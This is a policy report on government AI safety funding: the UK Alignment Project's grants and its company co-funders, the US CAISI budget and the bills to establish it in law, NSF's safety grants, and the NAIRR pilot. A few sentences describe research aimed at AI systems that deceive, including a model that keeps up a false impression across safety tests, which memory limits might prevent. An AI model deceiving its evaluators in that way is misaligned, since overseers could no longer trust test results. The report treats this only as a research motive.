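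Applicants first sent a short form with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned outputs and 200 on the budget, plus links to up to five earlier pieces of research. Assessors judged whether the idea was relevant, new, practical and likely to produce something usable, and whether the team could deliver it. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* scheduled the first results for one week after the September deadline. With more than 800 applications, assessors could have had to read nearly a million words in that week.

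This quick first stage removed about seven applications in eight and left 101, of which 60 eventually won grants. The institute had used 150 outside reviewers to make the first cut for its systemic grants, which had far fewer applications. A fast reading of short pitches probably favours people with a familiar name or a strong publication list, which works against the aim of attracting newcomers. The grantees work in eight countries, while the applicants came from 42.

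Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with a research sponsor. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. The institute had planned to announce its decisions in November 2025, but it announced them publicly three months later, together with the new money.

Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million, though the funders may consider larger ones. Successful teams can also receive computing credits and regular advice from the institute's alignment researchers. The institute pays monthly in arrears once a team has reported on its agreed milestones, and each team must submit a final report on its findings.

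The short length of the institute's direct grants is a weakness. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended only four to six months for projects that the institute funded directly, compared with six to 24 months across the whole programme. The short period probably reflects annual government budgets, since a project that began in November would need to finish by March to fall within one financial year. One applicant pointed out at a webinar that starting within two weeks of a decision left no time to recruit anyone. A six-month grant suits an existing team but cannot support a doctoral student, so bringing new people into the field depends mostly on the longer grants.

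### Three of the funded projects

LawZero, a non-profit organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks the source and reliability of information from the web so that the model can separate facts from opinions. In another part, one component proposes explanations and a second checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language, which should make their reasoning easier to follow. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency, or tendency to pursue its own aims, as possible, in the hope that the system will have less reason to deceive anyone.

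The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying mechanism design to AI systems. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested participants to a good outcome. Their project models how an AI system changes its behaviour as it learns what a user wants, and examines what designers could gain by choosing what the system remembers. Developers can erase a conversation from an AI system's memory, which employers cannot do with employees. In principle, a model would be less able to maintain a consistent false impression across safety tests if it could not remember the earlier ones.

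The Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Existing optimisers can produce strong models, but researchers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative whose results should follow a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a meaningful scale and examine whether researchers can use that predictability to steer training towards well-aligned solutions, even when a badly aligned one is simpler. The test at scale matters most because a method that is predictable in theory may still be too slow for large models.

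The three projects fit the economic case for public funding fairly well, since any developer could use the results. The LawZero grant raises a question about procedure, because Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. He may have played no part in the decision, and funders commonly ask advisers to step aside in such cases. But the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* contains no rule for applications from its advisers' organisations.

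### Whether AI companies should help to pay

The most direct argument for co-funding is that it paid for more research when the institute's own budget was due to fall. The government probably would not have provided the full £27 million alone.

Co-funding also lets a researcher reach many funders with one application and saves donors from having to hire reviewers. OpenAI cited the institute's experience, existing process and pool of reviewed proposals as reasons for contributing. A government with few specialists of its own can benefit in the same way.

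Access to computing is a more uneven benefit. Credits let university groups run experiments they could not otherwise afford, and the Stanford project is an obvious candidate for them. They are much less useful to economists who work mainly with mathematical models. Most researchers would also find them less valuable than cash, because credits cannot pay salaries.

OpenAI's own argument for funding outside researchers is that companies are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and huge amounts of computing, but have no particular advantage in many theoretical questions. Independent teams can also test assumptions that a company has built into its plans. The argument is reasonable, and outside research would matter most if the methods companies now rely on stopped working for more capable systems.

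The main objection to the companies' funding is that they have a stake in the results. Research showing that nobody could make a common training method safe would be expensive for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Even if no donor suppressed such a finding, researchers who hoped for another grant might choose a less awkward subject. The agenda may also suit the donors, because both of its aims concern how to build or contain advanced systems, not whether a company should build them at all. However, the institute had set that agenda before OpenAI and Microsoft joined.

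The companies are linked to the project through its advisory board as well as its funding. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted at the launch that the advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who also sits on OpenAI's board. Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind is also a member. Good advisers in this field often have such ties, and five of the seven advisers hold university posts. Still, a fund that depends on company money has a stronger reason than most to find some advisers with no connection to the industry.

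The project has several safeguards against different problems. The final panel is independent of the research sponsors, so staff cannot approve proposals they helped to write, but this does not protect against donor influence. OpenAI says its money does not influence selection, and the charity Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer the grant. OpenAI's claim is more believable because applications had closed and experts had reviewed the proposals before it announced its contribution. The same is not true of Anthropic and AWS, which backed the project from the beginning.

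One rule weakens these protections by letting each funder review and score applications by its own criteria and attach its own terms to the grants it pays for. This makes it easier to attract donors with different legal duties and interests, but it could also let a company favour the research it likes. There is no public evidence that any company has done so. The institute could settle much of the doubt by publishing, for each grant, who paid for it and whether the funder's scores differed from the panel's.

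Dependence on donors is a separate problem. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked the February announcement to questions about digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. DIGIT, a technology news site, called £27 million "a rounding error" beside the sums going into AI development and questioned how seriously the companies and the government took the project. A small fund can still do a great deal for a field with few researchers. But the relationship is uneven, because the Alignment Project would have lost a fifth of its money without OpenAI's contribution, a negligible cost to a company then close to a deal that would value it at $850 billion.

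The alternative to a shared fund may be one that the industry runs alone. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up, listed 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Funding is probably more independent when company money passes through a public institute, with many other backers and an outside panel. The case for co-funding is therefore fairly strong for basic research of the kind the Alignment Project supports. It would be much weaker for tests of a particular company's models, because one bad result could delay a product and the company would know in advance which findings it wanted.

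### No second round so far, and few results

In February 2026 ministers expected to open another round that summer, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The notice on the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* has since changed to say that the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason. DSIT's abolition in July may have caused delays, since its online portal had handled the applications, or the institute may have wanted to see how the first projects went. The Treasury's extra £120 million could pay for new grants, although its stated purpose was testing and standards.

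| | Systemic grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum announced | £8.5 million | £5 million | £15 million, later £27 million |
| Sum awarded | At most £4 million | Unknown | About £27 million |
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 100 in three months | Over 800 |
| Awards | 20 | Unknown | 60 |
| Share of applicants funded | Under 7% | Unknown | Under 8% |
| Later round | Promised, no sign of it | None promised | Promised, then postponed or dropped |

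Applicants to the Alignment Project were about as likely to succeed as applicants for the systemic grants, even though the awards were worth at least six times as much in total. Demand had grown along with the money, so a shortage of applicants does not explain why the later rounds did not happen. None of the three programmes has scaled individually, but the institute's combined grants grew quickly between early 2025 and February 2026, and then paused.

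The systemic projects were due to last about a year and should have ended by mid-2026, but the institute does not appear to have published an assessment of them against its own criteria. In a September 2025 update, BABL AI credited several of the projects with pioneering "systemic red teaming", or attacking a whole network of AI systems to find its weaknesses. None of the 20 project titles mentions this, and most of the projects were only about halfway through at the time.

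It is too early to judge the Alignment Project. Its shortest projects could have finished by the summer of 2026, but the two-year ones will run into 2028. Teams must send final reports to the project's staff, who will check whether the teams delivered what they agreed to, but the application rules do not commit the institute to publishing the reports.

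## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: a $10 million start and the dispute over its size

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the British institute, is a small office within NIST, the Department of Commerce's measurement laboratory. Its staff test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and develop testing methods that others can use. For fiscal year 2026 Congress allowed it up to $10 million. During 2026 the President and several members of Congress proposed between two and ten times that amount, but by early December Congress had not enacted any of the increases.

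### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in early November 2023, during the week of the Bletchley summit. Biden had just signed an executive order that gave NIST new work on AI, including writing guidance on testing the most capable models. NIST was a natural place for the institute because it had published a widely used guide to managing AI risks earlier that year. NIST also has no power to regulate companies, which probably made them more willing to share their models.

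An executive order cannot provide money, so NIST had to begin the work with its existing budget. Congress first funded the institute in March 2024, allowing it about $10 million in the explanatory statement for that year's spending act. That August, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He made it the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also wanted it to assess foreign AI systems. The institute had already been testing models for several of these risks, so its technical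 work changed relatively little. Like Peter Kyle in Britain four months earlier, Lutnick did not need a vote in the legislature to make his changes.

### The budget from 2024 to 2026

In fiscal year 2025, NIST ran on year-long stopgap funding (SpacePolicyOnline, *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next*, 2026). The funding came with no explanatory statement to set a sum for the institute.

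Trump signed the act funding NIST for fiscal year 2026 on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the year. Federal Budget IQ, a service that tracks federal spending, quotes the act's explanatory statement as giving "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work, of which "up to" $10 million was for the centre. The $10 million was a maximum, so NIST could have given the centre much less and still followed the statement, as long as its AI work as a whole received at least $55 million.

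Some reports have said that the centre received the whole $55 million, more than five times its actual allocation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that had lobbied for the money, made a smaller mistake when it wrote that the act allotted "up to" $55 million for NIST's AI work, because $55 million is the minimum.

The rest of the money pays for AI work elsewhere in NIST, such as measuring how well systems perform and writing guidelines and benchmarks. Some of this work counts as safety research under a broad definition, but NIST does not report how much. NIST's total spending on AI safety research therefore lies somewhere between the centre's budget and the $55 million.

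The figures in the table come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for all of NIST's AI work, $ million | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| Money committed, or due to be committed, $ million | 38.2 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Permanent posts in AI work | 81 | 93 | 127 |
| The centre's part of the budget, $ million | No separate sum | About 11 | 27 |

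NIST gives the centre's existing budget as $11 million, which is $1 million more than the maximum in the explanatory statement. It also budgeted $1 million more than the minimum for AI as a whole. The extra $1 million may be the same money in both cases, but NIST does not explain it.

The second row shows that NIST committed only three-quarters of its 2025 AI budget to contracts, salaries and other expenses. It had 81 posts but the equivalent of only 67 people working full-time. The year-long stopgap and the new administration's hiring freeze are likely reasons. NIST planned to commit $14 million more in 2026 than its budget for that year, apparently using money left over from earlier. The increase in commitments from $38.2 million to $70.0 million is therefore mostly delayed spending, since the budget itself rose by only 10%.

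Even so, AI did better than most of NIST's work. Between 2025 and 2026 the agency added 12 AI posts while its main research account lost 225 posts overall.

### What the 2027 request would pay for

For fiscal year 2027, Trump requested an extra $16 million for the centre, which would bring its budget to $27 million. This was the only increase he proposed in NIST's research account. He also proposed cuts totalling $145 million in nine other research areas, including quantum technology, biotechnology and cybersecurity.

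In a June briefing, however, NIST officials Gates and Szakal gave the centre's proposed budget as $28 million rather than $27 million. The two figures seem to come from different starting points. NIST first adjusts each programme's current budget for higher pay and prices, which for AI raises the $56 million that Congress enacted for 2026 to a base of $56.947 million. The $73 million request is $16.053 million above that base and $17 million above the enacted sum. Gates and Szakal appear to have credited the full $17 million increase to the centre. But $0.947 million of it covers higher costs across all of NIST's AI work, so $27 million is the better figure.

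NIST plans to spend $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign systems, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. This is new money, on top of the centre's existing budget of the same amount. The other $5 million is for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models. NIST describes this as promoting AI that protects free speech and American values, so some of it may not be safety research.

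The submission also breaks the increase down by what NIST would buy. The table groups its detailed categories.

| Use of the increase | $ million |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits for new staff | 5.1 |
| Equipment, supplies, communications and utilities | 4.4 |
| Research contracts and grants | 3.8 |
| Other services, travel and printing | 2.8 |
| Total | 16.1 |

The money would create 34 posts. Most are for scientists and engineers, including five specialists in AI evaluation and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. Three are administrative. The technical posts would pay about $144,000 or $169,000, far less than leading AI companies pay comparable researchers.

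A full year's salaries for all 34 people would cost $4.9 million. NIST budgeted for only three-quarters of that because it expected to hire people during the year, which is why the 34 posts count as 25 full-time staff in 2027. In the second year, the same people would cost about $1.7 million more, including benefits. If Congress then held the centre's budget at $27 million, NIST would have to cut that much from contracts, equipment or other costs.

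In return, NIST set a target of eight published reports on advanced AI models in 2027, compared with four if the centre did not receive the increase. From 2029 the target would be 12 a year, compared with five. In the first year the centre would have about two and a half times as much money but publish only twice as many reports, which is reasonable for a team that is still hiring. The target is a poor measure of the centre's value, because one careful study of a dangerous capability may be worth more than several routine reports, and some of the centre's most useful work may be confidential, such as warning a company about a flaw before release.

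### The House bill and the Senate draft

The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill for NIST by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill's total for NIST's laboratories is almost the same as what the President proposed and, according to the committee's Democrats, $119 million less than in 2026. The committee could therefore give the centre its full $27 million only by also accepting most of the President's cuts elsewhere in the laboratories.

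The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the Senate's version six months later, on 12 November, nine days after the midterm elections. It was a draft for the committee to debate and amend, and senators had not yet voted on it. The draft would give NIST $1.1 billion in total, according to a summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

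| $ million | Whole of NIST | The centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 enacted | 1,847 | Up to 10 |
| President's request for 2027 | 854 | 27 |
| House bill | 1,300 | No sum in the summary figures |
| Senate draft | About 1,100 | No sum in the summary |

The House total is larger than the Senate's, but it includes $275 million for projects chosen by members of Congress and is $1.025 billion without them. The Senate summary does not show how much of its $1.1 billion is for such projects, so it is unclear which version would give NIST's own laboratories more money.

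The centre's budget depended on a few words in the explanatory statement in 2026, and probably will again in 2027, so neither total settles it. The introduction to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI, alongside quantum science and weather research, among the fields that the money for NIST and two other science agencies should support. That is too general to show whether senators accepted the request for the centre, and even a sum agreed by one committee would be provisional.

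In early December, NIST was still running on stopgap funding that would expire on the 11th. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported talks on another stopgap that would last until late March. If it passed on the usual terms, the centre would spend nearly half the fiscal year at its 2026 rate and could not begin new activities during that time. Even if Congress granted the full request in March, NIST would have only six months left to hire the 34 people. They could not complete 25 full-time years of work by the end of September, so some of the money would probably go unspent or into contracts.

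### NIST's legal duties and the centre's lack of a statute

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added a section to NIST's founding law that requires it to develop measurement methods and support voluntary standards for AI, and to produce a framework for managing AI's risks. The centre's research therefore has a more specific legal basis than the British institute's.

The 2020 act also authorized $93.7 million for this work in fiscal year 2025, but NIST's AI budget that year was $51 million, just over half that amount. The authorization has since expired, yet Congress gave NIST more for AI in 2026 than in 2025. Neither the size of the authorization nor its expiry seems to have had much effect on NIST's AI budget.

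The duty belongs to NIST, and no law requires it to have a separate centre. A commerce secretary could close CAISI and move its staff to other laboratories without breaking the 2020 act, as long as the required work continued. The explanatory statement for 2026 names the centre, which gives it some political protection, but only for a year and without the force of a statute.

The centre also has no legal right to see a company's models. It can test an open model, which anyone can download, but needs the developer's agreement to examine any model before release. A law that created the centre would change this only if it also required companies to cooperate.

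### Bills to put the centre into law

Members of both parties tried to establish the centre in law in 2026. In February, Republican senator Todd Young introduced a bill on AI standards and measurement that included a part on an AI centre. His three co-sponsors included two Democrats, and the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2026).

In the House, Democrat Ted Lieu included the centre in a much broader bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). The bill would keep the centre's present name and require NIST's director to establish it, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations". It authorizes $10 million for fiscal year 2027 and nothing for later years. The section that creates the centre would expire after six years.

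Under Lieu's bill, the centre also could not require companies to share data, and no public body could regulate a company using information the company had given the centre. These limits might encourage companies to cooperate more openly, but if the centre learned about a serious danger from a company's own data, no regulator could act on that data.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill that advanced furthest, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in June with one Democratic and three Republican co-sponsors. It would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The Secretary of Commerce would have to establish the centre within 60 days.

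The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none on 25 June. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities. He proposed an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want to risk delaying the bill, and promised to work on the amount later. Obernolte conceded that nobody yet knew exactly how much the centre needed.

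The committee was readier to add work than money. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* records amendments that gave the centre three more tasks:

- developing standards for AI agents
- research into how to explain and interpret what models do
- assessing trends in AI systems that carry out AI research themselves

Members withdrew another amendment that would have added child safety assessments. On the same day they approved six other bills that would give NIST new work, including a national programme for reporting flaws in AI systems and a study of how to measure data centres' energy and water use.

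An authorization of $20 million would also have been less than the $27 million Trump had already requested. House rules allow members to object to an appropriation above an authorized ceiling. The House often waives those rules, but the bill could still have given opponents of a larger budget a new argument.

| Proposal for the centre | $ million a year | Fiscal years | Kind of sum |
|---|---|---|---|
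| Lieu's bill | 10 | 2027 | Authorization |
| Obernolte's bill | 20 | 2027–2032 | Authorization |
| President's request | 27 | 2027 | Request |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 100 | 2027–2032 | Authorization |

### The broader House bills after the summer

Obernolte was also working on a wider AI bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their discussion draft of 2 June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included a section on the centre. Roll Call reported that the draft also included a shared computing programme for researchers and safety rules for advanced models, and that it would override many state AI laws. Including the centre in the wider bill could win it votes from legislators who cared more about other parts, but it also tied a popular measure to the dispute over state laws, one of the most divisive questions in American AI policy.

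In July the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill taken from the draft. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that it would require audits and transparency reports from the companies that develop the most advanced models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House sent the bill to two committees.

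This partnership weakened after Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build new models with little human involvement.

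Republicans wanted to act before they lost control of the House. The Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* ("Republicans in the US try to entrench weak AI regulation"), reported that Obernolte hoped to see an AI bill from the summer pass the House before the new Congress opened on 3 January 2027. According to the article, the bill would provide $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. The newspaper does not name the bill, and the sum is five times what the Science Committee approved in June. If the figure is correct, Obernolte had revived it from his withdrawn amendment, though it would still be only an authorization.

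The full House does not appear to have voted on any of these bills by the start of December. Those that do not become law by 3 January will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. The centre will still have supporters in the new Congress. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. One of its leaders is George Whitesides, the Democrat who proposed that the centre track AI systems that do AI research.

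### Whether the small start led to growth

The centre's funding does not yet support the idea that a small first sum leads to a larger one. Its allocation was about $10 million in 2024 and up to $10 million in 2026. If its 2026 budget was instead $11 million and prices rose by 3% a year, it had about 4% more purchasing power than two years earlier. That is too little to count as scaling, especially as its work had expanded to include assessing Chinese models and measuring overall AI progress.

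The larger request for 2027 shows that the centre has the administration's support. NIST justified the request by citing "rapidly expanding demands" on the centre and the President's plan for AI, not a particular finding or an evaluation of the centre's first years. The request also came in the spring, before the incidents that probably helped the British institute win its increase in October. It therefore looks like a response to the growing importance of AI and to competition with China, which could have led Trump to request money for a testing centre even if Biden had never created one.

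The initial $10 million may have held later budgets down. The 2026 explanatory statement and Lieu's bill both repeated that figure. Stopgap laws strengthen this effect, since a programme that starts small usually stays small until Congress passes a regular act. The initial money may also have kept a team together through a change of president, and without it there might have been nothing to expand in 2027. The present record is not enough to separate these two effects.

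### How large the centre should be

Supporters of a larger budget can point to how few people the centre can employ. At the salaries in the 2027 request, a full-time employee costs about $200,000 a year with benefits, so the centre's $11 million would pay for about 55 people if it spent nothing on computing, equipment or outside experts. It has to pay for all three, which leaves fewer people to cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, foreign models and technical standards. The British institute has about eight times as much money, although most of the leading AI companies are American.

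The centre also takes up little of NIST's budget. In 2026 it accounted for about 0.6% of the total, while projects chosen by members of Congress took more than a third. Companies have some reason to want a capable centre too, since a respected public test can reassure customers. ARI organised a letter supporting more money for NIST, which AI companies signed alongside universities and advocacy groups.

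Opponents can answer that NIST might not spend a much larger sum well. It failed to commit a quarter of its AI budget in 2025, and researchers who can test advanced models are scarce and expensive. This is a good reason to increase the budget in stages, but it only weakly supports keeping it at $10 million, because the low spending in 2025 was probably due largely to the stopgap and the hiring freeze. NIST's plan to use the leftover money in 2026 also suggests that it had work waiting.

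Trump's request would expand the centre while cutting NIST's cybersecurity and privacy research by $4.5 million and its basic measurement science by $53 million. Reliable AI tests depend partly on expertise in those fields. Funding the centre's growth on top of NIST's existing budget would avoid this problem, but the House bill's total leaves little room for that.

Some people who want stronger safety research may also hesitate to expand a centre whose priorities depend so heavily on the administration. A future commerce secretary could use the same staff to promote American products abroad or to test models for political bias. Clear scientific duties in statute would reduce that risk, as would a requirement to publish methods and results. Lieu's bill would add a useful safeguard by giving staff and outsiders a confidential way to report breaches of scientific integrity.

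On balance, the case for about $27 million is strong, because NIST has published a plan that lists the posts, purchases and expected reports. The case for $100 million is harder to judge, because there does not appear to be a similar public plan for it and even Obernolte accepted that the right figure was uncertain. That sum would make more sense if Congress gave the centre a large new duty, such as testing every advanced model before release.

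Hiring rules could limit the centre as much as money does. Obernolte's bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could employ, and he withdrew an amendment to remove that cap on the same day he withdrew the one for $100 million. If the cap stayed, a much larger budget would go mainly to contractors and equipment, and the centre could still have too few experts of its own to check the contractors' work.

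## The US National Science Foundation: a safety grant programme and a computing pilot

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds a large part of American university research outside medicine. It supports outside researchers rather than testing AI models itself, as CAISI does. In 2023 it opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a grant programme for AI safety with a planned budget of $20 million over two years. In January 2024 it launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives people working on any kind of AI access to computing power, data and software. The grant programme has closed to new applicants, and a bill in Congress would make the computing pilot permanent.

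### Money and terms of the safety grants

NSF ran the grant programme with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had long funded research on risks from advanced AI, and Good Ventures, the foundation that then supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. In its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy said it was contributing $5 million, which NSF would pass on to researchers. If the $20 million included that grant, taxpayers supplied the other $15 million.

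A smaller project could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and a larger one up to $1.5 million over four. NSF expected to make at most five smaller and four larger awards at each deadline. Funding all nine at their maximum amounts would have cost $10 million per deadline.

A learning-enabled system is any system with a part that has learned from data, such as the vision software in a car. Michael Littman, an NSF division director, told Federal News Network that the aim was software that stays safe as it continues to adapt to new data. NSF wanted to apply lessons from bridge and aircraft engineering.

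Applicants therefore had to define precisely what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and propose a way to check it. For a delivery robot, safety might mean hitting a pedestrian less than once in a million trips, provided its cameras work and the pavement is dry. Applicants also had to test their methods in simulations or on prototypes, and those seeking the larger grants had to experiment on an actual system.

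NSF refused to consider projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of making a system more accurate. Without that rule, much ordinary machine learning research could have qualified. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against attackers, which ruled out much of the work on how people trick chatbots into giving dangerous help.

### What the grantees study

NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects in the first round, slightly more than it had planned. Most of the projects concern robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. A Princeton team is building a monitor that watches a robot's actions and intervenes when necessary. University of Virginia researchers generate rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software may fail, then use the failures to improve it.

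Only two of the 11 projects focus on systems that generate text or other content. Harvard researchers are looking for mathematical assurances that such systems will behave as intended. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois is developing algorithms to assess and enforce limits on what these systems produce.

A second round followed in 2024. Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, describes an $800,000 award to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at Illinois. Researchers often ask people to label a language model's answers as safe or unsafe, but this is slow and the results vary between labellers. Zhao and Zhang want to replace the labels with measures that a computer can calculate. One would estimate how far a user can trust an answer by comparing it with documents retrieved from the internet. They plan to use the results to retrain open models and to improve closed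 ones by prompting them repeatedly.

Another Illinois team received $800,000 to study neural networks that learn from linked data, such as bank transactions. These networks can fail when fraudsters change their methods. Adams (2024), in *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*, attributes the money to an "NSF AI-Safety program", probably the same one. NSF does not appear to have announced the second round's total, so it is unclear whether it spent the full $20 million.

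### How peer review works

NSF awarded the money through peer review, the usual method for university grants. Outside experts judge the proposals before the agency decides. The dates below are from the first round. The last two come from Augusta University's record of its $270,913 share of a joint project, *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*.

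| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| NSF publishes the call | 27 February 2023 |
| Applications close | 26 May 2023 |
| NSF announces the awards | 31 October 2023 |
| Augusta's grant begins | December 2023 |
| Augusta's grant ends | November 2026 |

The call, or solicitation, sets the subject and the rules. Applicants write a project description of up to 15 pages. A programme officer, who is usually a scientist, sends each proposal to between three and ten outside experts. They assess how much the project could add to knowledge and how it might benefit society. For this programme, they also assessed each proposal's definition of safety and the plan for testing it.

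The programme officer weighs the reviews and recommends to a division director whether to fund the proposal. If the director approves, a separate office checks the finances and signs the grant. NSF warns applicants that only this signature commits the government to pay, and that anyone who hires staff before then does so at their own risk.

Researchers report to NSF every year. They must submit a final report and a public summary within 120 days of the grant's end. NSF can delay their later grants if they fail to report.

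NSF limited the donors' role. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, and the donors could observe the review and read unsigned comments but could not vote. The separation is stricter than in Britain's Alignment Project, where each funder may score applications by its own criteria. The charity probably influenced the programme earlier, through the choice of subject. NSF wrote that the programme built on the three partners' "joint goals", and the call mentions systems that competently pursue unintended objectives, which have long concerned the charity.

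### Speed and choice of topic

Eight months passed between the call and the announcement, and at least another month before Augusta's project began. That is quick for a university grant, but OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks after NSF published the call. Researchers who proposed a three-year project in May 2023 were still working on it when AI agents became a main concern. They could adjust their methods, but NSF had chosen them to work on a different problem.

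The method also favours fields that already have experienced researchers. Most grantees came from control theory, formal methods and the study of computer-controlled machines, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania. These fields already had precise definitions of safety, so their members could easily meet NSF's requirements. Safety is much harder to define for a chatbot that gives medical or emotional advice. NSF had allowed proposals on general-purpose models, so the small number of such projects in the first round probably reflects who applied and what reviewers found convincing.

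### Two rounds and no successor

The February 2025 workshop was also the grantees' annual meeting. Its host, the ASSET Center, presented it in the announcement *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* as a way to broaden the programme's scope. The organisers invited specialists in language models and machine learning theory. One of the four discussion groups covered attacks and defences, which NSF had excluded from the grants.

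Participants called for a research programme that would bring these fields together. *Science of Safe AI* argues that government should pay for it because safety earns companies little. Many of the participants could apply for the grants, so they had an interest in that conclusion. Several NSF officials attended, including two of the programme's managers.

NSF does not appear to have opened a third round or a broader replacement. The programme's web page, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, is now marked "Archived" and gives no reason or successor. NSF had planned only two deadlines from the start, so the programme ended on schedule. Researchers can still propose safety projects to NSF's general computer science programmes, where they compete with every other topic in the field and have no reserved funding.

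The programme did not grow, even though it had met its target for the number of projects and its grantees had publicly argued for more funding. It spent about $11 million in its first year, was due to spend about the same in its second, and then made no new awards.

### A shared computing pilot

NAIRR addresses a different shortage, since university teams with good ideas for studying large models may not have the computers to try them. It is meant to give such teams time on powerful machines, along with data, models, software and technical help.

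Congress ordered a plan for a national AI computing resource in the same 2020 act that gave NIST its AI duties. A task force delivered the plan in January 2023 and estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Congress did not provide that money, but in October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order for NSF to start a pilot. NSF combined its own resources with those of other agencies and private partners. Nvidia offered about $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits.

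Much of the public contribution to the computing pilot was time on supercomputers that agencies already ran, so the pilot has no annual public budget to compare with the $10 million a year for safety grants.

NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2024) described the pilot as a "proof of concept" for the full resource. By July 2024, six months after the launch, the agency was extending the pilot beyond research to training, community outreach and classroom teaching.

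Safety was prominent in the early projects. Two Drexel University researchers joined the first group in an NSF pilot, apparently NAIRR, in May 2024, according to Drexel Magazine's *Matthew Stamm and Edward Kim*. The group aimed, among other things, to test AI systems and make them easier to interpret and less vulnerable to attack. One Drexel project used brain-inspired methods to make language models more transparent. There appears to be no figure for how much of the pilot's computing has gone to safety research since then.

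| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NAIRR pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Began | February 2023 | January 2024 |
| Recipients get | Cash, including for salaries | Computing, data, models, software and support |
| Subject | AI safety | AI research and teaching in general |
| Outside partners | Two philanthropic organisations | Federal agencies and companies |
| Position in December 2026 | No new awards | Bill approved in committee |

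### Why only one has a bill

In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to put NAIRR into law. Its sponsor was Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the bill on CAISI. According to Roll Call, he worried that advanced AI research might soon happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, and he wanted universities to be able to continue it. He also said NAIRR would help researchers and students develop safe and trustworthy AI.

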